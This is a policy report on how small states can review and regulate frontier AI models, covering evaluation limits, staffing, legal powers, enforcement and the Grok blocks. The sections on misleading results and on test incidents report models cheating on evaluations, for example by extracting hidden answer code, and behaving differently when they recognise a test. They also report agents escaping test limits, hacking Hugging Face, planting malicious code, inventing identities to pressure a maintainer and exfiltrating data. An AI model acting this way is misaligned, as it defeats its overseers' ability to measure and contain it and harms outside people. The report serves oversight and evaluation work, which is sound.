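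The written finding is that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and provides the first access to the network. An official who shortens this to "Kimi K3 can hack companies" leaves out both the kind of system and the conditions. The testers did not try a defended network, so officials also cannot conclude from the finding that a well-run bank is safe.

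A reader should also ask who approved the text. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. For that reason, METR said the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The four companies in METR's pilot earlier in the year had no right to approve the public report, but they could withdraw without this being disclosed. METR acknowledges that needing good relations with them influenced some of its judgments.

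### Time, staff and money

Outside testers' access before release can range from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is long enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

Figures for staff time are rare. Neither the Kimi K3 assessment nor METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the number of people, their hours or the total cost. One of the few public figures comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation of a hacking incident for which three people worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. That is at most 18 person-days on site, plus the time it took to write the 91-page report, for an inquiry into a single week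 of events. A full review of a new model covers more, so several person-months seems a reasonable guess, but no evaluator has published the number.

Skilled people to build the tests and interpret the results cost more than computing, at least for a few runs. Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that mapping the risks, devising the tools and applying them can take several months or more. At $85 each, ten attempts on the simulated network by each of seven models would cost about $6,000. Dias also reports that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, which is an obstacle for a university group in a poor country but a modest sum for a government. Developers have covered some of these costs for METR by giving it free access and tokens.

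### Why results can mislead

Models increasingly cheat on tests. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon changed enormously depending on how METR treated these attempts.

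| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, though a developer in a hurry could have quoted whichever one it preferred. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, led METR to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

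In AISI's hacking tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's staff check results by hand before publication and believe they have caught every case so far, but they warn that such checks may not keep up with more capable models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An office that reruns a test and reads only the final score will miss the cheating.

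A model can get an inflated score without cheating during the run if the test's questions and answers were in its training data, because it may have memorized them. An office can check for this by writing 50 new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score falls sharply.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. In early 2026, UK AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The institute reports that the agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research.

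Reviewers cannot tell how often a model recognizes a test just by counting how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or it may recognize them without writing that down. METR saw it reason a good deal about the test environment, which makes the first explanation hard to accept by itself.

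Developers also change models after testing, often without letting outside testers test them again. In the first review, Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. UK AISI reports that a later version with the same name completed it in six of ten, and also completed Cooling Tower three times. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

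### When agents under test acted on real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on real computers outside the test. At OpenAI, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

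Anthropic traced its four incidents to tests built by one outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the system to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, partly by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, and found none as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the permitted task. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the activity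 began on 25 July and its security team noticed only on 28 July, when data left the system through an anonymising network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, badly written instructions led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to finish, but agents also broke the limits when they had the right information. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Models can recognise tests, but they may also mistake the real world for a test.

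A secure test facility therefore needs a network with no connection to other government systems, and internet access limited to named sites. Someone other than the person who built the test should confirm that the restrictions work and that the task has a legitimate solution. A monitoring system has to track each run in real time and be able to stop it. AISI is adding much of this, but Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

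A ministry office with three staff can't monitor a three-day test around the clock, so it should not run hacking agents on its own machines. If an agent broke into a hospital abroad during a test, the ministry would be accountable.

### What a small team should take on

| Task | What it mainly requires | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading safety reports critically | Careful readers and some statistics | The office |
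| Repeating public question-and-answer tests | Paid model access and free software | The office |
| Testing local languages | Fluent speakers | The office |
| Testing local fraud | Police and bank investigators | The office with those investigators |
| Checking national infrastructure | Facts about the systems in use | Operators, with questions from the office |
| Hacking trials with agents | A sealed facility and live monitoring | An outside evaluator |
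| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons tests | Specialists, secret information and sometimes laboratories | A large state institute or its partners |

Reading reports critically requires no computing power. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. An official who has worked on a household survey could spot several of these flaws in the survey.

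Free software has made public tests easier to repeat. UK AISI has released Inspect, a program for running evaluations, along with a library of ready-made tests. A newer tool, optstop, saves money by ending a test once the result is precise enough, and another, Transect, helps people follow what an agent did. The office should start with question-and-answer tests. ExploitBench is also public, but running it means asking a model to write working attacks, so it should be run in a sealed facility.

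Local language tests are probably the best use of a small team's time, because few others will do them. Suppose the office gives a model the same 200 dangerous requests in English and in the local language, and the model refuses 95% of them in English and 85% in the local language. The margin of error on this ten-point gap is about six points, so the difference is probably real. With only 50 requests, the margin would be about twelve points, and the office could not tell whether the difference was real. Reading all 400 answers at a minute each takes less than seven hours.

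Translating an existing test is not always enough. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an American test of social bias that left out caste. Before testing a model, they checked each question template by hand, had people confirm that the new templates made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and devised new ways of scoring. A small country could start with one language and one kind of harm.

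Fraud would be a sensible harm to test for. According to Dias, criminal groups' use of AI for scams is among the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia. The office could ask banks for a dozen recent cases, such as fake messages from a mobile-money service, and test how much of each scheme a model will help with. Investigators can then judge whether that help improves on what scammers already do. The office could adapt a method AISI has published for measuring this in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

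For national infrastructure, the useful work is mostly finding out what systems and defences are in place. The Kimi K3 finding applies to small, vulnerable and poorly defended networks, so the office can ask each hospital group how quickly it installs security updates and whether anyone watches for intruders at night. Operators with capable staff can also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, as AISI's engineers did with their research platform.

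When the office pays an outside evaluator, it can ask for more than a foreign report would contain. The contract should set a minimum effort in tokens and expert hours. It should also guarantee access to the full transcripts and the right to publish unfavourable conclusions. There is reason to name the person who must check that the test is cut off from the internet, given Anthropic's experience.

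A small office should not try to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, even if it can recruit a biologist. Good test questions about making a pathogen are themselves sensitive, and the office would need several kinds of specialist to tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one. State evaluators such as UK AISI can draw on national-security expertise that a small country is unlikely to have. The office can instead ask a foreign institute how much more the model helped a novice than the internet alone would.

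## Building the reviewing body: powers, staff and shared capacity

Governments have been quicker to set up bodies that can evaluate AI models than to give those bodies any power. Schwab and colleagues documented this in an August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the European Union. The researchers worked from original legal texts. Claude proposed many of the entries, a researcher checked each one, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a full search found no rule on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. They studied only the law on paper, so their counts don't show whether an agency has the staff to do its job.

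One study found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across sixteen jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only four of those require an evaluation. Of the 136, ninety allow self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow both. Most do not specify what result would count as a pass.

The study also lists 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. About half have enforcement powers, but governments created only 31 of the 144 specifically for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a safety institute or similar evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on evaluation findings.

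### What Korean law requires

The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of Korea's AI act as one. Article 30 looks like the wrong article. In the English version of the act listed under Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), it is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while Article 32 is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety".

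Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates Article 32. A company whose system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The decree that accompanies the act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and limits these duties to systems that also use state-of-the-art technology and whose risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

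Korea requires developers to assess the risks of their most powerful systems, but Article 32 does not specify a test or require an outside evaluator. The abstract's claim holds only if "evaluation" means testing a model and excludes risk assessment. The duty has probably had little effect so far. Park thought only a few American models exceeded the threshold, and the International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year.

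### Connecting a finding to a decision

One argument for keeping evaluators powerless is that developers may share more with testers who can't punish them. Britain's AISI has had early access to models for years on this basis. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers can withdraw cooperation at any time, and that the institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security.

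A small state has less to lose by giving its reviewers power, because developers are unlikely to offer it early access anyway. The law could require whichever authority can block a service to respond within ten working days when the reviewers report a serious danger, and to publish its reasons if it decides to do nothing. The reviewers would then not need to issue orders themselves, and could work in a separate organisation from the enforcers without their findings getting lost.

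The office also needs three less obvious powers: to demand documents that a developer has already given another regulator, to show confidential papers to named foreign evaluators, and to hire an outside expert without a six-month tender. The last power is important because a developer could release a model before the tender ends.

A government can get some of this without a new statute. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its guideline on government purchases requires suppliers to pass checks and tests before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In a country where companies treat guidance as optional, officials would have to put the same conditions into contracts.

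### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers depends mostly on whether the office tests models itself. Suppose that developers release 25 frontier models in a year, that a thorough review takes 60 person-weeks (five people for twelve weeks), and that each reviewer works 44 weeks a year. The office then needs

25 × 60 ÷ 44 ≈ 34 reviewers.

If it only checks other people's reviews, at three person-weeks each, it needs

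25 × 3 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.7 reviewers.

These inputs are assumptions, some better supported than others. The number of releases is plausible, given the April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass the EU's compute threshold. Three person-weeks is slightly more than the 12 working days in the reliance procedure outlined earlier. The figure of 60 person-weeks has the weakest support because evaluators don't publish their staff time. Dias's estimate of several months or more supports the assumption of twelve weeks but not that of a five-person team. A review that uses existing tests might take 20 person-weeks.

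| Staff time per model | 10 releases a year | 25 releases a year | 50 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 person-weeks (checking others' reviews) | 0.7 reviewers | 1.7 reviewers | 3.4 reviewers |
| 20 person-weeks (running existing tests) | 4.5 reviewers | 11 reviewers | 23 reviewers |
| 60 person-weeks (thorough review) | 14 reviewers | 34 reviewers | 68 reviewers |

The table assumes that releases are evenly spaced, but developers often launch models within days of each other. If five models arrived at once, an office of three could check the outside reviews in five weeks. Thorough reviews of the same five models would take 34 people almost nine weeks if every reviewer could do every job, and longer in practice because a biologist can't do a hacker's work.

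An office that relies on others should still have at least three reviewers. With only two, a holiday or resignation would halve the staff. A third can cover absences and has time to respond to incidents and talk to hospitals and banks.

### What the larger institutes spend

Only 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the office's new powers took effect in August 2026. That is close to the 34 reviewers in the calculation, and those 40 people also have to write guidance and prepare cases.

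Budgets are hard to compare because most institutes belong to larger organisations, and the best-known figures date from their early days and don't show what they spend today. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress provided $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. Singapore gave the role to a university research centre that had started with S$50 million for broader work on digital trust. Japan and Korea placed their institutes inside existing technology agencies, and Korea planned for about 30 staff. A country of one million people would struggle to match even the smaller of these budgets.

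Pay may be a bigger problem than the total budget. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base salaries for senior technical staff of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute, so even the lowest UK salary for these roles exceeds the highest EU one. However, the UK institute starts policy staff at $49,000, slightly less than the AI Office does. Both bodies pay their policy and legal staff significantly less than the leading AI companies do.

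Britain's approach is worth copying on a small scale. A government could exempt two or three technical posts from its civil-service pay scale. At the middle of the British range, base pay would be about $450,000 a year for three senior reviewers and about $5.1 million for 34. Salaries could be lower in a poorer country, though not by as much as local wages suggest, because these reviewers can also work remotely for foreign companies.

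The institutes also differ in their access to computing power. The British one has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power were still unclear in March 2026. Dias cites a study that found that 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, are in the United States, and that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. A small state can rent capacity, but commercial clouds are poorly suited to sensitive tests, and some of the largest belong to companies that develop frontier models. Limited computing power is a minor obstacle for an office that mainly reads reports and runs question-and-answer tests.

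### Where to put the office

A new agency can have a clear mandate and a director with no other duties. But three reviewers would need people to handle payroll, contracts, legal work and computer security, so the support staff could outnumber them. Passing the legislation to create an agency can also take years. Kenya's proposed AI commissioner depends on a bill that is still in committee, and Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024.

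A unit inside an existing regulator can start sooner than a new agency. The regulator usually has funding and contacts in other agencies already, but it may bring habits from its old work.

Telecoms regulators know how to deal with foreign technology companies, but Park thinks this background may have distorted Korea's AI act. Telecoms law protects the customers of a network. Under the ministry's reading of the act, if a company buys software that screens job applicants, the protected "user" is the company, and most of the duties do not cover the applicants. Park helped draft a competing version of the law and is hardly neutral, but the example is a fair warning for frontier models, because the people most at risk may never have used the model.

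Financial regulators can get results without waiting for a legislature. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is guidance, but an institution that ignores it risks its licence. The same approach can't cover hospitals or chatbots sold directly to the public.

A cybersecurity agency has staff who can interpret a hacking evaluation and may already have a secure facility. It is also used to secrecy, which makes foreign institutes more willing to share reports with it but could leave the public with no explanation of its decisions. If it belongs to an intelligence service, it might prefer to exploit a flaw rather than report it. Standards bodies, one of which houses the American centre, understand laboratories and accreditation but rarely have the power to stop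 a sale.

For most small states, a civilian cybersecurity agency is probably the best host for the reviewing body, with the central bank and the health regulator enforcing decisions in their own sectors. The three reviewers would have technical colleagues there to consult, which matters more than the host agency's name. They would still need biological expertise from outside.

#### A regional office

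Suppose ten countries each spend three person-weeks checking each of the same 25 reviews, for a total of 750 person-weeks. If one regional team did the checking and each country added half a week per model for local languages and infrastructure, the total would be 200 person-weeks, with 75 for the regional team and 125 for the countries. Fifteen countries in a region could even staff the thorough reviews if each contributed two or three people, though they would need to find the right specialists.

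The medicines schemes in the Caribbean and Africa show that regional reviews can work, but also that they stall when each country adds its own delay after the joint recommendation. Countries that want a regional AI office could start without a treaty. Three neighbours might divide the year's model reviews among themselves, use one report template, and each make their own decision within 20 working days.

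### Accrediting outside auditors

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill (February 2026) and Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill (November 2025) would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, much as other authorities approve financial auditors or testing laboratories. Neither bill had passed by July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues finished collecting rules. Dubai's financial free zone went further and issued a certification framework in 2026, using powers its data-protection commissioner already had over certification bodies.

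Accreditation shifts much of the work to outside auditors, but the regulator still has to judge which auditors are competent. Testing laboratories often prove their competence by analysing a sample whose contents the accreditor knows. A regulator could do something similar by giving applicants an open-weight model with a hidden weakness, such as a safeguard that fails in Swahili, and seeing who finds it. A foreign institute would probably have to prepare the model. Until local firms can pass such a test, the regulator could accept auditors approved by another country.

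Few people anywhere can do this work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a training programme for AI safety researchers that has supported only several hundred people since 2021, and investigates whether IT consulting firms could supply more people. The paper's researchers estimated the number of qualified staff from online CVs and set practical trials lasting several days. Consulting firms employ plenty of engineers and have offices in many countries, but they also earn money by installing AI for clients, so a firm might have to assess a model that another of its departments sells.

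Even the EU pays for some outside expertise. Schwab and colleagues report that METR has a contract to help the AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, one of five risk areas in which the Office sought outside help. METR has also relied on free model access from developers. A regulator can accept that kind of conflict of interest if the evaluator discloses it and someone else checks the most important results. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer might leave nobody to hire.

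### Money, conflicts of interest and appeals

An office of three that paid British salaries and spent another $150,000 on test access, travel and outside experts would cost about $600,000 a year. If it reviewed 25 models a year, a fee of $24,000 per model would cover that. A frontier developer could easily afford the fee, but a small one might decide not to release its model in the country. The government should collect the fee for the treasury and give the office a fixed budget for several years, so that the reviewers don't lose money when they refuse a model. Taxes will have to cover part of the cost, because nobody will pay the fee for reviewing an open-weight model that its developer never submitted.

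Outside auditors have a similar problem if the developer chooses and pays them, because an auditor known for critical findings will get less work. The developer could instead pay into a fund that the office uses to hire an auditor. The developer could object to an auditor who worked for a competitor, but the office would make the choice.

In a country of one million people, the few AI experts probably know each other and may advise the same startups. The Korean act has an article on excluding members with conflicts of interest from its national AI council, and another that treats some people as public officials when applying penalties. A small state could apply both ideas to its reviewers and outside experts. But an office with three reviewers loses a third of its staff when one has to withdraw from a case, so it should arrange in advance to borrow a replacement from a neighbouring country's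 office.

Confidentiality rules should protect trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker, but they should not keep the office's decision secret. The office could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's system and keep only its notes, so it would not have to guard files that foreign spies might want.

A developer whose model is refused needs somewhere to appeal. An ordinary court may know nothing about AI, and the industry minister has an interest in the outcome. A judge sitting with two experts, at least one from abroad, could decide appeals within 20 working days. The refusal should stay in force during the appeal, since a dangerous model could cause harm in that time. Customers and rival companies will also want to challenge approvals. The law should allow this only for those who can show a specific safety concern, because hearings would otherwise take up much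 of a three-person office's year.

#### Keeping testing apart from promotion

Korea's science ministry promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI act. It also runs the country's AI safety institute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The act contains chapters on fostering industry and on trustworthiness, and the ministry runs its help desk for companies through a software industry association. An official who has promised investors growth will find it harder to publish a bad result, though none of this proves that the ministry has suppressed one.

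The US Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting and licensing nuclear reactors until Congress split them between two agencies in 1974. A small state may not be able to afford two agencies, but it can at least appoint the head of the reviewing office for a fixed term, fund the office separately from industrial policy, and let it publish findings without a minister's permission.

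### What states can already share

Any office can get some expensive work for free by downloading AISI's testing software and reading the evaluations that the British and American institutes publish. Evaluation bodies also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of safety institutes with ten members, including Kenya. In 2025 the network published joint tests of how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A small member can lead this kind of work because it may have the only fluent testers. The network has no power to approve a model or make a developer provide one.

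On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They call on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to ensure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories include Kenya, Moldova and Singapore, but not the United States, China or Britain.

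The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The text on the Government of the Netherlands website commits them to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and creating a public repository, which could hold test protocols, tools and results. Google and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

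| Resource | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI's testing software and ready-made tests | Available free |
| Published evaluations by the British and American institutes | Available for some models |
| Joint tests by the international network | Some results published |
| Common evaluation framework | Promised in Paris |
| Standard format for findings and a shared repository | Promised in Paris |
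| Access to "trusted evaluation" for every region | Requested in the Call, with no provider named |
| International institution for standards and verification | Proposed for study in the Call |

Neither text sets a deadline or a budget. In the Paris text, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a country that has no arrangement with them gains no right of access to their models. The declaration also refers to safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. A small state could use that wording to adopt another country's standard instead of writing its own.

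Dias wrote *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, after interviewing 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The brief recommends that developing countries decide what to check from their own national risk assessments, choose suitable methods, build capacity, set criteria and cooperate with other countries. It describes reviews of how a company organises its safety work as an easy place to start. This is a sensible starting point for an office without computing power, as long as it doesn't treat good management as evidence of what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that in partnerships with richer countries, the better-resourced side tends to set the agenda. A small state can reduce that risk by bringing its own list of questions.

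The signatories of the Call have not defined "access to trusted evaluation". It could mean reading an unpublished report, commissioning a test or examining an unreleased model, though most countries seem unlikely to get the last of these. Small states could ask for something less demanding, such as a named person at each large institute who answers questions about its evaluations within ten working days. If 20 countries each asked one question about each of 25 models a year, and each answer took an hour, the answers would take 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year.

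## Enforcing rules on foreign developers

A small regulator can refuse to approve a model or attach conditions to it, but the developer may have no office, staff or property in the country. The state can fine the developer, but courts in the United States, Britain and many other countries generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. The developer can ignore the fine unless it wants to do business in the country later. To have any effect, the government has to act through people and companies in its jurisdiction, such as the hospital that buys the model or the telecoms operator that carries its traffic.

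### Seven points of control

| Point of control | Who has to obey | How people get round it | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Suppliers to the government | Officials use personal accounts | Before a ministry uses the model |
| Licences of banks and hospitals | The licensed institution | Staff use personal accounts | Before the institution uses the model |
| Cloud resellers | Cloud companies with local offices or contracts | Customers buy from the developer or through a foreign account | Before local sale, or after |
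| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | Users open the website instead | Mostly after launch |
| Payment | Local banks and card companies | Free versions, foreign cards | Mostly after launch |
| Required local representative | The developer | The developer ignores the rule | Before local launch |
| Network blocking | Telecoms operators | Users connect through another country | Mostly after launch |

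Purchasing terms are the easiest of these to enforce, because a dissatisfied government can stop paying. The contract can require safety documents, notice of changes to the model and a right to switch the service off. However, suppliers can refuse to bid, and the terms protect only the government's own use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes binding, reciprocal public procurement among middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and European countries, mainly to build up their own industries. More modestly, several small governments could put the same safety clauses in their contracts for the same office software.

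A regulator that licenses banks or hospitals can sometimes use its power over them to enforce rules on their foreign suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act bars financial firms from using a critical technology supplier from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being named as critical. The supplier complies because it would otherwise lose every bank in the EU as a customer. In October 2026 the British government proposed a similar approach for AI, in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment could cover a developer anywhere in the world as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. This approach is weaker in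 a country with only a few banks, because a developer might prefer to give up those customers rather than comply.

Cloud resellers often have local staff and contracts, so the state can forbid them from offering a model to local customers until the office has accepted it. This covers most large companies, which tend to buy through a cloud provider, but a startup can buy directly from the developer with a credit card.

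App stores can remove an app in one country and leave it available elsewhere. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea for about ten weeks while the privacy regulator examined it. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Payment controls are less effective because most chatbots have a free version. A government could tell local banks to refuse payments to a named developer, as some countries do with foreign gambling sites, but this would mostly affect businesses that pay for API access.

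Requiring a local representative gives officials someone to send questions and legal papers to. The EU requires one from most foreign developers of general-purpose models. A representative with no assets can't pay a fine, so the state needs another way to enforce the requirement. In July 2022, Indonesia blocked several services, including PayPal and the games store Steam, for failing to register with its communications ministry. Several of the companies registered within days, but the ministry had to reopen PayPal temporarily so that people could withdraw their money. OpenAI has also registered, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. Indonesia has about 280 million people, and a company might accept being blocked in a country of one million rather than register there.

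All seven controls restrict what residents can use. They don't stop an attacker abroad from using a blocked model against the country's hospitals, so a government that blocks a model with strong hacking capabilities still has to fix its hospitals' software.

### The blocking of Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. People had been using it to "undress" women and children in photographs. The Indonesian dates below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*, and the date Malaysia's block ended comes from Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

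| | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | Investigation, 7 January | Notice to X and xAI, 3 January |
| Block | 10 January | 11 January |
| Legal basis | A 2020 regulation on private online services | Section 233 of a 1998 communications law |
| What X gave the government | A written commitment to comply and improve the service | Confirmation that it had added the required safeguards |
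| Access restored | 1 February, with conditions | 23 January |
| Length of block | 22 days | 12 days |

Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia needed an AI law to restrict access to Grok. Article 9 of the Indonesian regulation requires online services to ensure that they don't contain or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. The ministry also described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a serious violation of human rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* records that the Malaysian regulator acted after people repeatedly misused Grok to make sexual images of women and minors. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that both governments acted quickly partly because they had already blocked pornography and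 gambling sites. On 15 January, the Philippines announced its own ban.

Malaysia's regulator gave X two chances to respond before acting. X replied to the notices of 3 and 8 January, but according to TechNode Global, its answers relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator considered this insufficient because the danger came from the tool's design. It imposed the block eight days after the first notice.

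X had started to change Grok before either block. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also promised Indonesia stronger technical protections, limits on some features and an incident-response procedure, according to Marketech APAC. Authorities in Britain and California were investigating too, so the two Asian blocks were not the only pressure on X, but they did get the company's attention. xAI had answered Fortune's questions about the bans with the words "Legacy Media Lies", but X's representatives met Malaysian officials ten days after the block began.

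The blocks were incomplete while they lasted. Malaysian accounts on X could still get replies from Grok days after the order, and anyone with a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, could reach the rest of the service. Nobody seems to have counted how many people did. Trajano warns that bans by single countries can lead users to get around them and push harmful content into less regulated places. A block also can't protect a woman in Jakarta from someone in another country who uploads her photograph to Grok.

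Both governments restored access based on what X told them. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that an Indonesian official called the company's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". An office of three could have done some of that evaluation in a day. Staff could upload photographs of themselves, with written consent, and make 100 attempts in local languages to get a forbidden image. If every attempt failed, the true success rate for similar requests would probably be below 3%. A more skilled attacker might still succeed more often, but the office would have some evidence of its own.

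The case is encouraging for countries that want to act quickly after release. But Grok's misuse was easy to see because people posted the images publicly. Officials would have no such sign that a model had become good at attacking power companies, at least until somebody used it to attack one.

### Whether strict rules cost a country access

In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, an essay on Oxford University's law blog, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that countries that use models without developing them keep real power over how businesses use them. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, they reason, but many can build products on one, and a state can punish those local companies without help from abroad. With no dominant firm in this market, companies have less power to resist enforcement. Firms that follow the rules will want the state to catch competitors that don't, and may sue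 them. The government also has a better chance of hiring staff when it isn't bidding against a few very rich employers.

This works for duties that a local company can carry out, such as having a person check loan decisions. But if the fault is in the model, fining a six-person startup won't fix it, and all the startup's competitors may depend on the same three developers. Hacker and colleagues accept that foreign developers are much harder to control. They recommend that countries form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. They write that states can also try to gain bargaining power as large buyers of AI, but whether that would work is uncertain.

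Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that the country might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law binding developers, and that no country could pass one alone. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. British officials similarly worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

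Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release either. Events in the autumn support this point. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The White House then blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain had no law requiring such tests at the time, so avoiding a legal requirement had not secured its access.

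Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, argues in *Import Imperatives* that most countries cannot build frontier models and should secure access to them through long-term agreements between governments and developers. He warns against burdening foreign AI with regulation to protect weaker domestic products, but this objection to protectionism leaves room for safety rules that treat domestic and foreign models alike. He also thinks buyers can rarely enforce the precise terms of ordinary API access, so regulating through standard contracts may not work. The kind of national agreement he recommends could include safety terms if the country had enough to offer in return.

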